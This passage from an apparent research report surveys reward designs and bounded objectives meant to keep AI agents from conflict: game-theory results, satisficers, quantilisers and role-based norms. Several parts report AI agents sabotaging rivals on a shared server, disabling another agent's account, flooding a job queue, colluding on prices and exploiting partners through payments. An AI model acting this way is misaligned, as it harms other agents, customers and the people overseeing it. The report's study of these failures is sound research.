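- **Cleanup:** Apples grow in a field only if the water supply is clean enough. Waste builds up constantly, and agents have to leave the field to clear it. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would rather pick apples while others clean.
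- **Harvest:** Apples regrow much as in Perolat and colleagues' game, so the group gains if agents hold back instead of stripping an area bare.

In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam that takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did badly in both games, as independent learners had in earlier games of this kind.

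Guilt helped most in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had it, two regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. An agent that feels guilty about being ahead can reduce the guilt by cleaning, since this gives the others more to eat. Envy did not help, because fining an agent for not cleaning does little to teach it how to clean.

In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, and one envious agent among five was enough. It fined agents that took too much, and they learned to hold back. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that these signals work partly because they penalise greed straight away, long before the apples run out.

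An envious agent that is behind gains from its rival's losses, like the spiteful agents in the bargaining examples. In Harvest, fines used up a large part of what the group gained from sustainable picking. In another test, two players sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed the richer player's apples, and envious agents pressed it although it brought them no apples. A reward that counts other agents can therefore cause conflict as well as prevent it, depending on the sign of the weight.

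Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality, and left envy out. For two agents, their formula is

*u* = (α *r*_self^ρ + (1 − α) *r*_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight an agent puts on itself, and a lower ρ makes it care more about equality. As shown earlier, no weighted sum could make an assistant choose benefits of (4, 4) for its two users over both (10, 0) and (0, 10), but this formula can. With α at one half and ρ at 1, the formula is an ordinary average, so (4, 4) scores 4 and the other two options score 5 each. With ρ lowered to one half, (4, 4) still scores 4, but the other two score only 2.5 each.

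Wei and colleagues also had agents compare the rewards they expected in future, instead of those already received. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents collected more in total and shared it more equally than selfish agents or agents using Hughes and colleagues' formula. Concern for others led agents to contribute, and concern for equality led them to share the work.

### Social value orientation

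Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several kinds. Some people maximise only their own results, while others maximise the group's welfare or other people's benefit. Competitive people maximise their advantage over others.

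McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward by treating the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle, and it maximises its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target:

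*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *w* × |target angle − θ|

The experimenters trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

| Population | Average group reward in HarvestPatch | Average group reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
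| All selfish (0°) | 588 | −10 |
| All prosocial (45°) | 666 | 1 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Equal concern for self and others barely helped, whereas even a small weight on others' rewards helped in the pasture. One reason may be that the angle depends only on the ratio between an agent's reward and the others' rewards. A group in which everyone earns 1 meets a 45° target just as well as one in which everyone earns 100, so the target gives agents no extra reason to raise the group's total reward. McKee and colleagues also chose *w* by testing populations of altruists, which may have favoured high targets.

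The altruistic populations earned high total rewards, but a small share of the agents collected most of them. Some agents served the others whatever group they joined. Varied targets produced agents that adapted better to the others in their group. In Cleanup, such a mixture earned more than three times as much as altruists alone, though results differed a lot between populations.

### Agents that pay each other

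So far the designer has decided how much each agent cares about the others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, left each agent with its own private aim but let it pay the others. Their method, called LIO, works in a loop:

1. The agents play a game. Each one also gives rewards to the others according to a payment rule, which depends on what it saw them do.
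2. Every agent updates its behaviour to increase its reward from the game plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play again, and each one checks how the changes in the others' behaviour affected its own reward from the game. It adjusts its payment rule to increase that reward, minus the cost of the payments.

Like LOLA, described earlier, this takes account of how other agents learn, but it influences them through payments instead of retaliation.

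In a test called Escape Room, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but it can leave only while another agent pulls a lever, which lowers that other agent's reward by 1. With two players, the best possible total is 9. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total because no agent had a reason to pull the lever. LIO agents came close to 9. With three players, two of which had to pull the lever, they came close to the best total of 8. In Cleanup, one agent learned to clear the waste, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the first for cleaning.

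Adding only a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner worked only in some runs. Giving reward lowers the giver's own reward immediately, while the benefit comes from changes in the recipient's behaviour in later games. A learner that accounts only for the current game therefore leaves out that benefit.

When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent learned to defect while paying the other to cooperate. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. A payment between 1 and 2 would leave both better off than mutual defection, but their combined result is −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues say it is an open question how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others. Payments could also support collusion,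 for example if one seller paid another not to undercut it.

#### Contracts

A contract fixes payments in advance. Suppose both players in this report's prisoner's dilemma sign one under which a lone defector pays the other player 3 of the 5 it wins.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Both players gain by signing even if neither cares about the other, because each expects 3 with the contract and 1 without it. But someone has to observe who defected and collect the payment, which brings back the commitment problem from the bargaining examples.

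A fixed payment also has to be the right size. If every payoff in the game were ten times larger, a lone defector would get 50, pay 3 and keep 47, well above the 30 for mutual cooperation. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, designed a method called DRIVE for such cases. An agent whose latest result is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that figure. Both then adjust the rewards they learn from.

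For example, if a lone defector reports a reward of 5 to a partner that has been averaging 0, the partner replies with −5. The defector adds this to its reward and learns from a total of 0, while the partner subtracts it from its own and learns from 5. This swaps the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited, so cooperation becomes the better choice for both. Because the adjustment grows with the payoffs, the method works whatever their size.

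Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in a version of Harvest with twelve. They scaled or shifted the rewards in four ways during training. DRIVE agents kept cooperating under three of them. The fourth repeatedly brought rewards close to zero, and cooperation dipped and then recovered. LIO still performed well in four-player Coins but did much worse in the other games. However, each change affected every agent's rewards in the same way. In practice, one firm's agent might earn reward in dollars and another's in completed tasks, and the difference between their rewards would be meaningless.

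### Learning what to reward

Designers can also infer a reward from examples of good and bad group behaviour instead of writing the formula themselves. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) did this in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a shared apple tree. Halfway through each episode, the researchers removed some of the apples. They scored how well the group coped using each agent's consumption, the apples left, the inequality between agents and the time between meals. An algorithm then searched for a reward whose total would be higher over a high-scoring episode than over a low-scoring one.

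Some of the resulting rewards made agents so cautious that they preserved the apples and hardly ate. The best version added the learned reward to a private one for eating. In tests with three new disturbances per episode, agents with this mixture ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes and ate more overall than agents with ordinary rewards. In a larger world with four agents, those with the mixture ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for agents with purely private rewards.

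The successful version still needed researchers who understood the problem to pick six features by hand, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple. More general versions did less well, possibly because 500 episodes gave them too little to learn from.

### Who would adopt such a reward alone?

On the pasture, difference rewards lead to the best total if all ten agents have them. But suppose the agents have different owners, and one owner gives its agent a private reward. That agent enters even as the sixth user. The other five users now have a difference reward of −1 each, so one of them leaves, and the private agent keeps its place. If agents with difference rewards are equally likely to get the remaining places, their owners earn the following:

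| Owners who choose private rewards | Average earnings of those owners | Average earnings of the other owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.9 | – | 9 |

An owner earns more by choosing a private reward, whatever the others do, but all ten do worse if everyone chooses one. The owners' choice of reward is therefore a social dilemma, like the agents' choice of whether to graze.

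The experiments support this. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt worked only when nearly the whole group felt it. Piche and colleagues' unconditional cooperators were just as easy for greedy partners to exploit. A lone envious agent changed the behaviour of a selfish group, but it had to give up reward to fine others while everyone shared the benefit.

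This choice does not arise when one organisation owns all the agents, as NASA would with a team of rovers. Tumer and colleagues compare their approach to American rules against insider trading, which deter profitable but harmful trades by threatening prosecution. Regulators have to add penalties to motives that people already have, whereas a designer who controls every agent can choose the motives. Competing firms, like regulators, cannot choose everyone's motives, so they would need an enforceable agreement to use rewards that count each other's agents, or agents that count a partner's rewards only if the partner counts theirs.

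### Who measures the total, and whose total is it?

A difference reward requires someone to know the group's total reward and estimate what it would have been without each agent. This is easy on a grid where the designer can see every token. In a market, it means working out what a firm's rivals and customers would have earned if the firm had stayed out. Hughes and colleagues point out that a group's combined reward may be unavailable for privacy reasons, but their method also lets each agent see what the others are earning. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues needed a full view of the game and the exact time of each disturbance to score an episode.

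Firms also have reasons to misreport. A firm might understate its earnings so that other agents hold back on its behalf. DRIVE depends on honest answers, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false ones could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. An agent that refuses to answer does less damage, though a defector that sends no requests may escape its penalty for a while. Altmann and colleagues assume that agents apply the adjustments to their own learning, but an owner could switch those adjustments off.

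Someone must also decide whose interests the reward counts. In the simulated market with two sellers, combined profit was 0.68 when both charged the high price, 0.49 when only one did and 0.44 when neither did. If each seller's agent maximised combined profit, it would charge the high price whatever the other did, and the cartel would hold without threats or a price war. Rewards that count only fellow agents can therefore make collusion easier, and the remedy is to include customers in the total. But customers have no learning agent that reports their losses, so a designer would have to estimate those as well.

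### Does this answer the original argument?

Difference rewards, guilt and prosocial targets show that reward-maximising agents do not have to come into conflict. An agent with a difference reward still maximises its reward, and it leaves the crowded pasture because leaving raises that reward. But these designs work by making the reward less private, so they do not count against the narrower claim that private rewards cause trouble where agents share a resource. Someone who expects firms to deploy profit-maximising agents can accept all these results and still expect those agents to overcrowd the pasture.

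Payments and contracts are a better answer to that person. A LIO agent still pursues only its own reward from the game, and so does a player that signs the contract above. They cooperate because the payments change which actions earn the most reward, as the fee on the pasture did. If someone can enforce such arrangements, agents acting for rival firms could accept them without having to value each other's profits.

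Apart from Piche and colleagues' bargaining games, this evidence comes from small learners in payoff tables and grid games with a few kinds of action. How far it generalises also depends on what agents learn from the reward. Just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, an agent with a guilt term in Cleanup might learn that clearing waste earns reward, without learning to avoid getting ahead at others' expense. Such an agent would seem considerate in Cleanup but could still strip the orchard in Harvest.

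## Bounded and context-dependent objectives

One reply to the argument that reward maximisers will fight is to give them rewards that count other agents' interests. Another is to build agents that aren't maximisers. An agent that stops once it has enough, works on a single task or wants different things in different roles may have no reason to fight over the remaining resources.

Developers can limit an agent in several ways. Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to buy flour.

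| What the bakery limits | Example | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Buy 100 sacks and no more | Bribe a supplier to get them |
| Optimisation pressure | Choose at random from the better tenth of what a human buyer might do | Anything that human buyers often do |
| Time and scope | Buy flour for this shop only, and stop on Friday | Use any method until Friday |
| Means and authority | Use listed suppliers and ask before signing a contract | Buy far more than the shop needs |

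Limits on amount, time and scope restrict an AI system's ends, because they define what counts as success and when the task is finished. Limits on means rule out particular ways of achieving those ends. Limiting optimisation pressure makes extreme methods improbable without specifying them.

### Agents that have enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer has a target, or aspiration level, and stops searching when it finds an option that meets the target.

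Two satisficers can escape the prisoner's dilemma with a very simple rule. Each repeats its last action if that action paid at least 2, and otherwise switches. With the same payoffs as before, play goes as follows:

| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Both cooperate (3, 3) |
| Both defect (1, 1) | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Both cooperate (3, 3) |
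| One cooperates, one defects (0, 5) | Both defect (1, 1) | Both cooperate (3, 3) |

The agents reach mutual cooperation within two rounds from any starting point and stay there. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs, care about the other's success or plan ahead. With this target, the rule is the same as win-stay, lose-shift, so the pair recovers quickly from an accidental defection.

However, only targets above 1 and no higher than 3 lead to cooperation from every starting point. If the target is 4, even mutual cooperation falls short, so two cooperators both switch to defecting, get 1 each and switch back. They never settle, and they average only 2. If the target is 1, two agents that start by defecting are satisfied and never switch. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports a similar pattern among players who copy a neighbour when they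 are dissatisfied. Moderate targets led to almost complete cooperation, and very high ones removed the benefit.

A fixed target also leaves an agent open to exploitation. Against a partner that always defects, the satisficer scores 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Both are below its target of 2, so it switches every round and averages 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, so it has no incentive to change.

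Limiting how much each agent wants removes the motive to fight only if all the agents can reach their targets at once. On the crowded pasture, where each of *x* users earns 10 − *x*, five agents with a target of 5 all reach it. A sixth agent with the same target earns nothing if it stays out, but if it enters, all six earn 4 and miss their target.

### Targets that adjust

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't pick the right target in advance, so some researchers let the target change during play. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) studies pairs of satisficers that repeatedly play a game with two actions. A player changes its action only if its last payoff fell short of its target, and a larger shortfall makes a change more likely. The target moves toward the payoffs the player receives, apart from occasional random shocks. The paper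 proves that if targets move slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

*Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) uses a similar model to explain why such players don't simply learn to defect. If both players are cooperating, with targets near 3, and one tries defecting, it gets 5 and becomes more inclined to defect again. Its partner gets 0 and also becomes more inclined to defect. Once both defect, each gets 1, far below its target, and both become inclined to go back to cooperating. The pattern resembles deliberate punishment, although neither player plans to punish the other.

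This works only if the same two players keep meeting. If partners change every round, the victim's reaction falls on somebody else and the defector keeps its gain. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) modelled a large population of this kind in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* and found partial cooperation. AI agents that mostly deal with strangers would be in a similar position.

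Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the approach to more agents and more choices. Each agent divides *M* units of a resource between a private goal and a group goal. In one of their two-player examples, *M* is 10. Each player gets 1 if both give everything to the group and 0 if neither gives anything. If only one gives everything, it gets −0.25 and the free-rider gets 1.25. An agent that reaches its target repeats its last choice, and otherwise it picks a new one at random. It then updates its target α:

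new α = λ × old α + (1 − λ) × reward

A λ close to 1 makes the target move slowly. The agents' targets start out of reach, so at first they keep trying actions at random. As the targets fall, full cooperation is usually the first outcome that satisfies everyone. Pairs of these agents mostly ended at or near full cooperation, while Q-learners mostly ended up giving nothing. Larger groups did worse. With ten agents and a moderate number of choices, the average reward dropped towards 0.5, half the reward for full cooperation.

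A falling target also helps an agent stop cooperating with a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose λ is 0.9 and the satisficer starts with a target of 2 and cooperates in the first round. Its target drops below 1 after eleven rounds. From the twelfth round on, it always defects, and both agents get 1 per round.

With more choices, the target may sink too far before the agent happens to try giving nothing. The agent can then settle on a small contribution and remain exploited. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that, against partners that never contribute, an agent whose starting target is high enough learns to give nothing with a probability of at least

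1 − (*M*/(*M* + 1))^*T*

Here *T* is the number of rounds during which giving nothing is the only choice that satisfies the agent, and it grows as λ approaches 1. If *M* is 10, the formula guarantees a probability of roughly 60% when λ is 0.99 and over 99.9% when λ is 0.999, but the agent takes about ten times as long to settle at the higher value. Stimpson and Goodrich also warn that a coalition of clever agents could manipulate a satisficer.

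Crandall and Goodrich (2004) proved in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* that the same algorithm also reaches outcomes on or close to the Pareto frontier in most other non-zero-sum games, with a probability that designers can bring as close to 1 as they like. The result requires targets to start high and move slowly. The main exceptions are games in which one agent has an action that earns a fairly high reward whatever the others do. That agent may settle for the action and never discover an outcome that would be better for everybody.

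Slow adjustment isn't always best. Roy's *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate* pairs a player whose target changes over time with one that makes the best immediate reply, in a game where both prefer the same outcome. The players coordinated on that outcome most of the time if the first player's target changed fast enough and the second player occasionally made mistakes.

### Satisficers among other algorithms

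Most of these proofs pair satisficers with each other or with very simple opponents. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in many two-player games, each lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. It ranked them on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in tournaments.

| Algorithm | Overall place out of 25 |
|---|---|
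| S++ (uses a moving target to choose among several strategies) | 1 |
| Bully | 3 |
| S (plain satisficing with a moving target) | 5 |
| Q-learning | 15 |
| A generalised form of tit-for-tat | 16 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 20 |

Plain satisficing did much better than Q-learning, which tries to maximise reward, so aiming for a good enough reward doesn't necessarily hurt performance. Win-stay, lose-shift, which does well in prisoner's dilemmas, did badly across the full range of games because it doesn't adapt to its partner.

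In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, the winner, S++, first tried to bully its partner and turned to fair strategies only when bullying failed. Against some weaker learners, it kept bullying and earned more than they did. An agent that bases its target on what it believes it can get will raise that target when it meets a partner that gives in.

S++ also had trouble cooperating with people. When it played with a human, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of humans didn't cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then let players exchange simple messages about their plans. Whatever role the target played, in a later study with 66 volunteers these messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and the algorithm.

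### Stopping short of the maximum

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human buyer might take and how often they would take each one. It ranks those actions by expected value, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random, weighted by how common each is in the base distribution. A maximiser would instead always take the highest-ranked action, however strange.

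If *q* is one tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as probable as it was in the base distribution. If human buyers would sabotage a rival in 1 case out of 10,000, the quantiliser would do so in at most 1 case out of 1,000, even if sabotage scored best. Taylor proved more generally that, for any cost that is never negative, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

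The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilises three times, with *q* at one tenth each time, could make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as probable as it is under the base distribution. The agent could instead choose a whole plan at once, but then it needs a base distribution over plans.

Quantilising does more to prevent attacks than to prevent overuse. Few herders poison a neighbour's animals, so a quantiliser that imitates herders would rarely do it. But herders ordinarily send one more animal to a crowded pasture, and doing so scores well on a private objective, so the quantiliser would go on overgrazing. Likewise, a quantiliser that imitates sellers would fix prices in a trade where sellers already do so.

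*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) describes the SatisfIA project, whose agents have to meet constraints instead of maximising anything. The project treats maximising as unsafe unless the objective perfectly matches what people want.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm for keeping an expected total within a target range. Suppose a firm wants an expected profit between 40 and 50, when anything from 0 to 100 is possible. For each action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected profit it could still reach. If the range is 60–100 for one action and 0–30 for another, the agent sets a target of 60–70 for the first and 20–30 for the second. Choosing each with equal probability gives an expected profit of 40–50. The agent then repeats the procedure at the next step, using the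 target for the action it chose.

An agent like this has less to gain from force. Seizing the whole pasture earns 9, while a fair rota averages 2.5. A maximiser with a 60% chance of winning would attack, because attacking earns 5.4 on average. An agent that wants an average between 2 and 3 has no reason to attack, since the rota already gives it enough. But an attack with a 28% chance of success also averages about 2.5, so it meets the target just as well as the rota does.

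If many policies meet a target, choosing among them at random is safe only when the harmful ones are scarce. The designer can instead select a policy that does well on general safety criteria, an approach Heitzig's project also studies. To prevent conflict, those criteria would have to count harm to other agents, and much of the protection would then come from the criteria rather than the modest target.

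### Tasks that end

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI doesn't have to consist of agents with open-ended goals. People could get the same abilities from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a book or designing a bridge, with bounded resources and in a bounded time. Resources that a translation service could use only next year, such as a power station, wouldn't help it complete its task.

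Short tasks remove one motive for conflict but also weaken a motive for cooperation, because an agent that stops on Friday loses nothing if its partner retaliates by refusing to deal with it on Monday. If the agent works for a bakery, the bakery would lose something, so the agent has to consider the bakery's reputation beyond the end of the task.

A finite task doesn't guarantee restraint before the deadline, either. The agents on Anthropic's shared server each had only one program to migrate, but they sabotaged one another. Nothing in the task ruled out disabling a rival's account.

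Narrow scope helps more when it keeps agents apart. Anthropic also had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a computer game in a shared codebase. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents changed the same files, and many of their changes conflicted and were not accepted. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes were accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. The newer Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files heavily and still got their changes accepted. Keeping to separate files can therefore prevent conflicts between agents that are poor at working together, but it also means they work together less. It doesn't help when several agents need the same file.

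### Limits on means and authority

A rule against touching another agent's account would have blocked some of the sabotage. The rule works whether or not the agent's goal is finite, provided the agent can't break it. The system can enforce it by withholding access, whatever the agent's motives.

It is hard to list the right means. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue used only ordinary requests. Banning requests would have stopped all work, so the system needed a limit on how many each agent could make. Sellers that match each other's prices also only read public listings and set their own price. An agent under strong pressure to reach its goal is likely to find whatever harmful method the rules have left open.

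It therefore makes sense to limit both an agent's goals and its methods. An agent that wants 100 sacks of flour has less reason to look for loopholes than one that wants as many as possible, and if 100 sacks are hard to get, the ban on bribery still applies. An agent should also have a permitted way to fail. If it can stop and ask the bakery when no allowed method works, it doesn't have to choose between breaking a rule and giving up unnoticed.

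Limits can also apply to a whole market. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for linked markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Its permeability is how much events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. They don't expect a useful sandbox to be completely sealed, but guardrails could make it less permeable. Designers would have to put these in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person could react. Lower permeability limits the damage a conflict does outside the sandbox, but it doesn't make the conflict less likely.

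### Goals that depend on the situation

Limiting an agent usually still leaves it with one objective. Shard theory, which the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, makes the more radical claim that AI agents don't have a single fixed objective. It holds that reinforcement learning produces many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each active only in certain contexts.

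For example, suppose developers reward an agent for getting from place A to place D, and the best route goes through B and C. One agent might want to reach D all along and plan the route. Another might want B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They behave identically in training, so the reward can't favour one over the other, and the difference would show only in an unfamiliar place.

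Supporters add that there are far more ways for an agent's goals to change between situations than to stay constant. An agent can rank three outcomes in six ways. If its ranking may differ in each of ten situations, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible combinations. Only six of these have the same ranking in every situation.

But training doesn't pick combinations at random. A single goal may be easier for a network to learn than ten unrelated ones, and may carry over better to new tasks. A capable agent might also try to protect its current goals from change. Counting possibilities is a reason to doubt that every AI system is a maximiser with one fixed aim, but it doesn't show how common such maximisers will be.

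There is some evidence that existing models' goals depend on context. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking varied with the kind of input. Language models that share fish in one simulation may also form cartels in another, which shows that a context-dependent goal can be hostile. The fights on Anthropic's server showed that an agent can attack a rival without having a lifelong aim.

A lasting agreement requires stable goals, just as a long campaign for power does. If an agent promises to share a resource in one situation but wants something else in the next, its partner can't rely on the promise.

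#### Appropriate behaviour

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats context-dependence as a foundation. It starts from the idea that people often decide what to do by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one, rather than by calculating what will benefit them most. The answer depends on their role, the setting and the group, and groups maintain these standards by approving of some behaviour and penalising the rest.

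Language models seem well suited to this way of deciding because they learn to continue patterns in human text. For example, a hotel's booking agent that loses a room to a competitor could offer the guest another date, as a competent clerk would. Like most clerks, it wouldn't consider breaking into the competitor's account. Norms can also settle disputes over which deal to choose. If both sides accept that the first to ask gets the room, they don't need to bargain over it.

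*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, rather than with the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. Everyone with a stake in a system's role should help negotiate its standards. A human accountant works for a client but may not falsify the accounts, even if the client wants this. Similarly, a pricing agent could serve a shop under standards that customers had helped to write, including a ban on fixing prices with competitors.

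The two proposals differ most when common practice is harmful. If traders in some market usually collude, an agent that copies them will collude too. Negotiated standards could forbid this, but someone has to organise the negotiation and decide who has a stake. The parties may disagree, just as firms would over a reward that counts each other's profits. Still, people disagreeing about standards in advance is less dangerous than agents fighting over a server.

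Norms also differ between groups. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that had learned American and Indian driving rules got in each other's way even though each behaved appropriately by its own standards. When the norm is about fairness or retaliation, each side may blame the other and punish it. A negotiated standard prevents this only among agents whose developers have adopted it.

Anthropic observes that language models have inherited the content of human norms, but not necessarily the disposition to act on them unprompted. Training on private reward eroded cooperative habits in Piche and colleagues' experiments, so a role written in a prompt may not withstand it either.

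There is little direct evidence on whether roles prevent conflict between AI agents. Anthropic told some of its game-building groups which teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, and this made little difference. But those instructions divided up work and didn't set standards for treating other agents, and the groups were not in a dispute. The truces between Mythos 5 agents are more encouraging because the agents set aside a literal reading of their instructions, though nobody has shown that they did so because of a sense of what their role required.

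### Local stewards

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, combines limited scope with local standards by proposing many small AI stewards in place of a few systems that optimise for everybody. Each would serve a particular community or place under a limited mandate, and answer to the people there. Tang compares them to kami, spirits in Japan's Shinto tradition that can belong to a single river or grove and have no ambition to take over the next.

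Unlike a profit-maximising agent, a steward of this kind has no reason to expand, and the people who live with its decisions can correct it. It can also learn local customs that a global system might miss, much like the self-governing communities that Elinor Ostrom studied.

Stewards can still come into conflict where their responsibilities overlap. Suppose a river supplies 100 units of water, and the stewards of two villages each have a mandate to secure 60. Neither mandate exceeds what its village needs, but together they require 120. The upstream steward can take its 60 and leave 40, and its duty to its own village gives it no reason to take less. The villages would need an agreement about sharing water in dry years, and perhaps a body with authority over the whole river. That body could also have a limited mandate, but it would need the power to overrule either steward.

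Tang's proposal is more a vision of how to organise AI than a tested design. Ostrom's cases show that local management can work among people who know one another, share a history and can impose penalties. It is an open question whether AI stewards would inherit those conditions or undermine them by acting faster than their communities can meet and decide.

### Will anyone keep the limits?

Voluntary limits are another social dilemma, because a firm that limits its agent may lose to one that doesn't. In the pasture example, an owner gains by letting its agent graze out of turn, just as it gains by choosing a private reward when the other agents' rewards count everyone's payoffs.

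Crandall and colleagues' tournament suggests that this pressure varies. A satisficer that adjusts its target can compete with many maximising learners, and a business may prefer an agent that stops and asks over one that earns slightly more but gets the business sued. The pressure should be strongest where agents can take from others without consequences. Enforced limits on access help there, since an owner can't remove them by changing its agent's instructions.

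Narrow mandates also limit what agents achieve when there is no rival, so owners will want to widen them for reasons other than greed. In another of its tests, Anthropic compared two ways of using Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. Independent agents that each had a fixed area to search found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. A group of 45 agents that could look anywhere and talk to each other found 266, using 27 million tokens. About half of the group's finds lay outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Inside those areas, the two methods were roughly equally efficient, so the fixed areas explain much of the difference.

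The evidence that bounded objectives can prevent conflict comes almost entirely from small algorithms playing games defined by payoff tables. For quantilisers, constraint-based agents and AI stewards, the support so far consists of proofs about single agents or analogies with people. A more direct test would put copies of one language model into the same dispute under different limits, such as a smaller target, a deadline, restricted access or a professional role. Anthropic's shared-server experiment compared different models but gave all of them the same freedom to act, so it can't show which limits would have prevented the sabotage.
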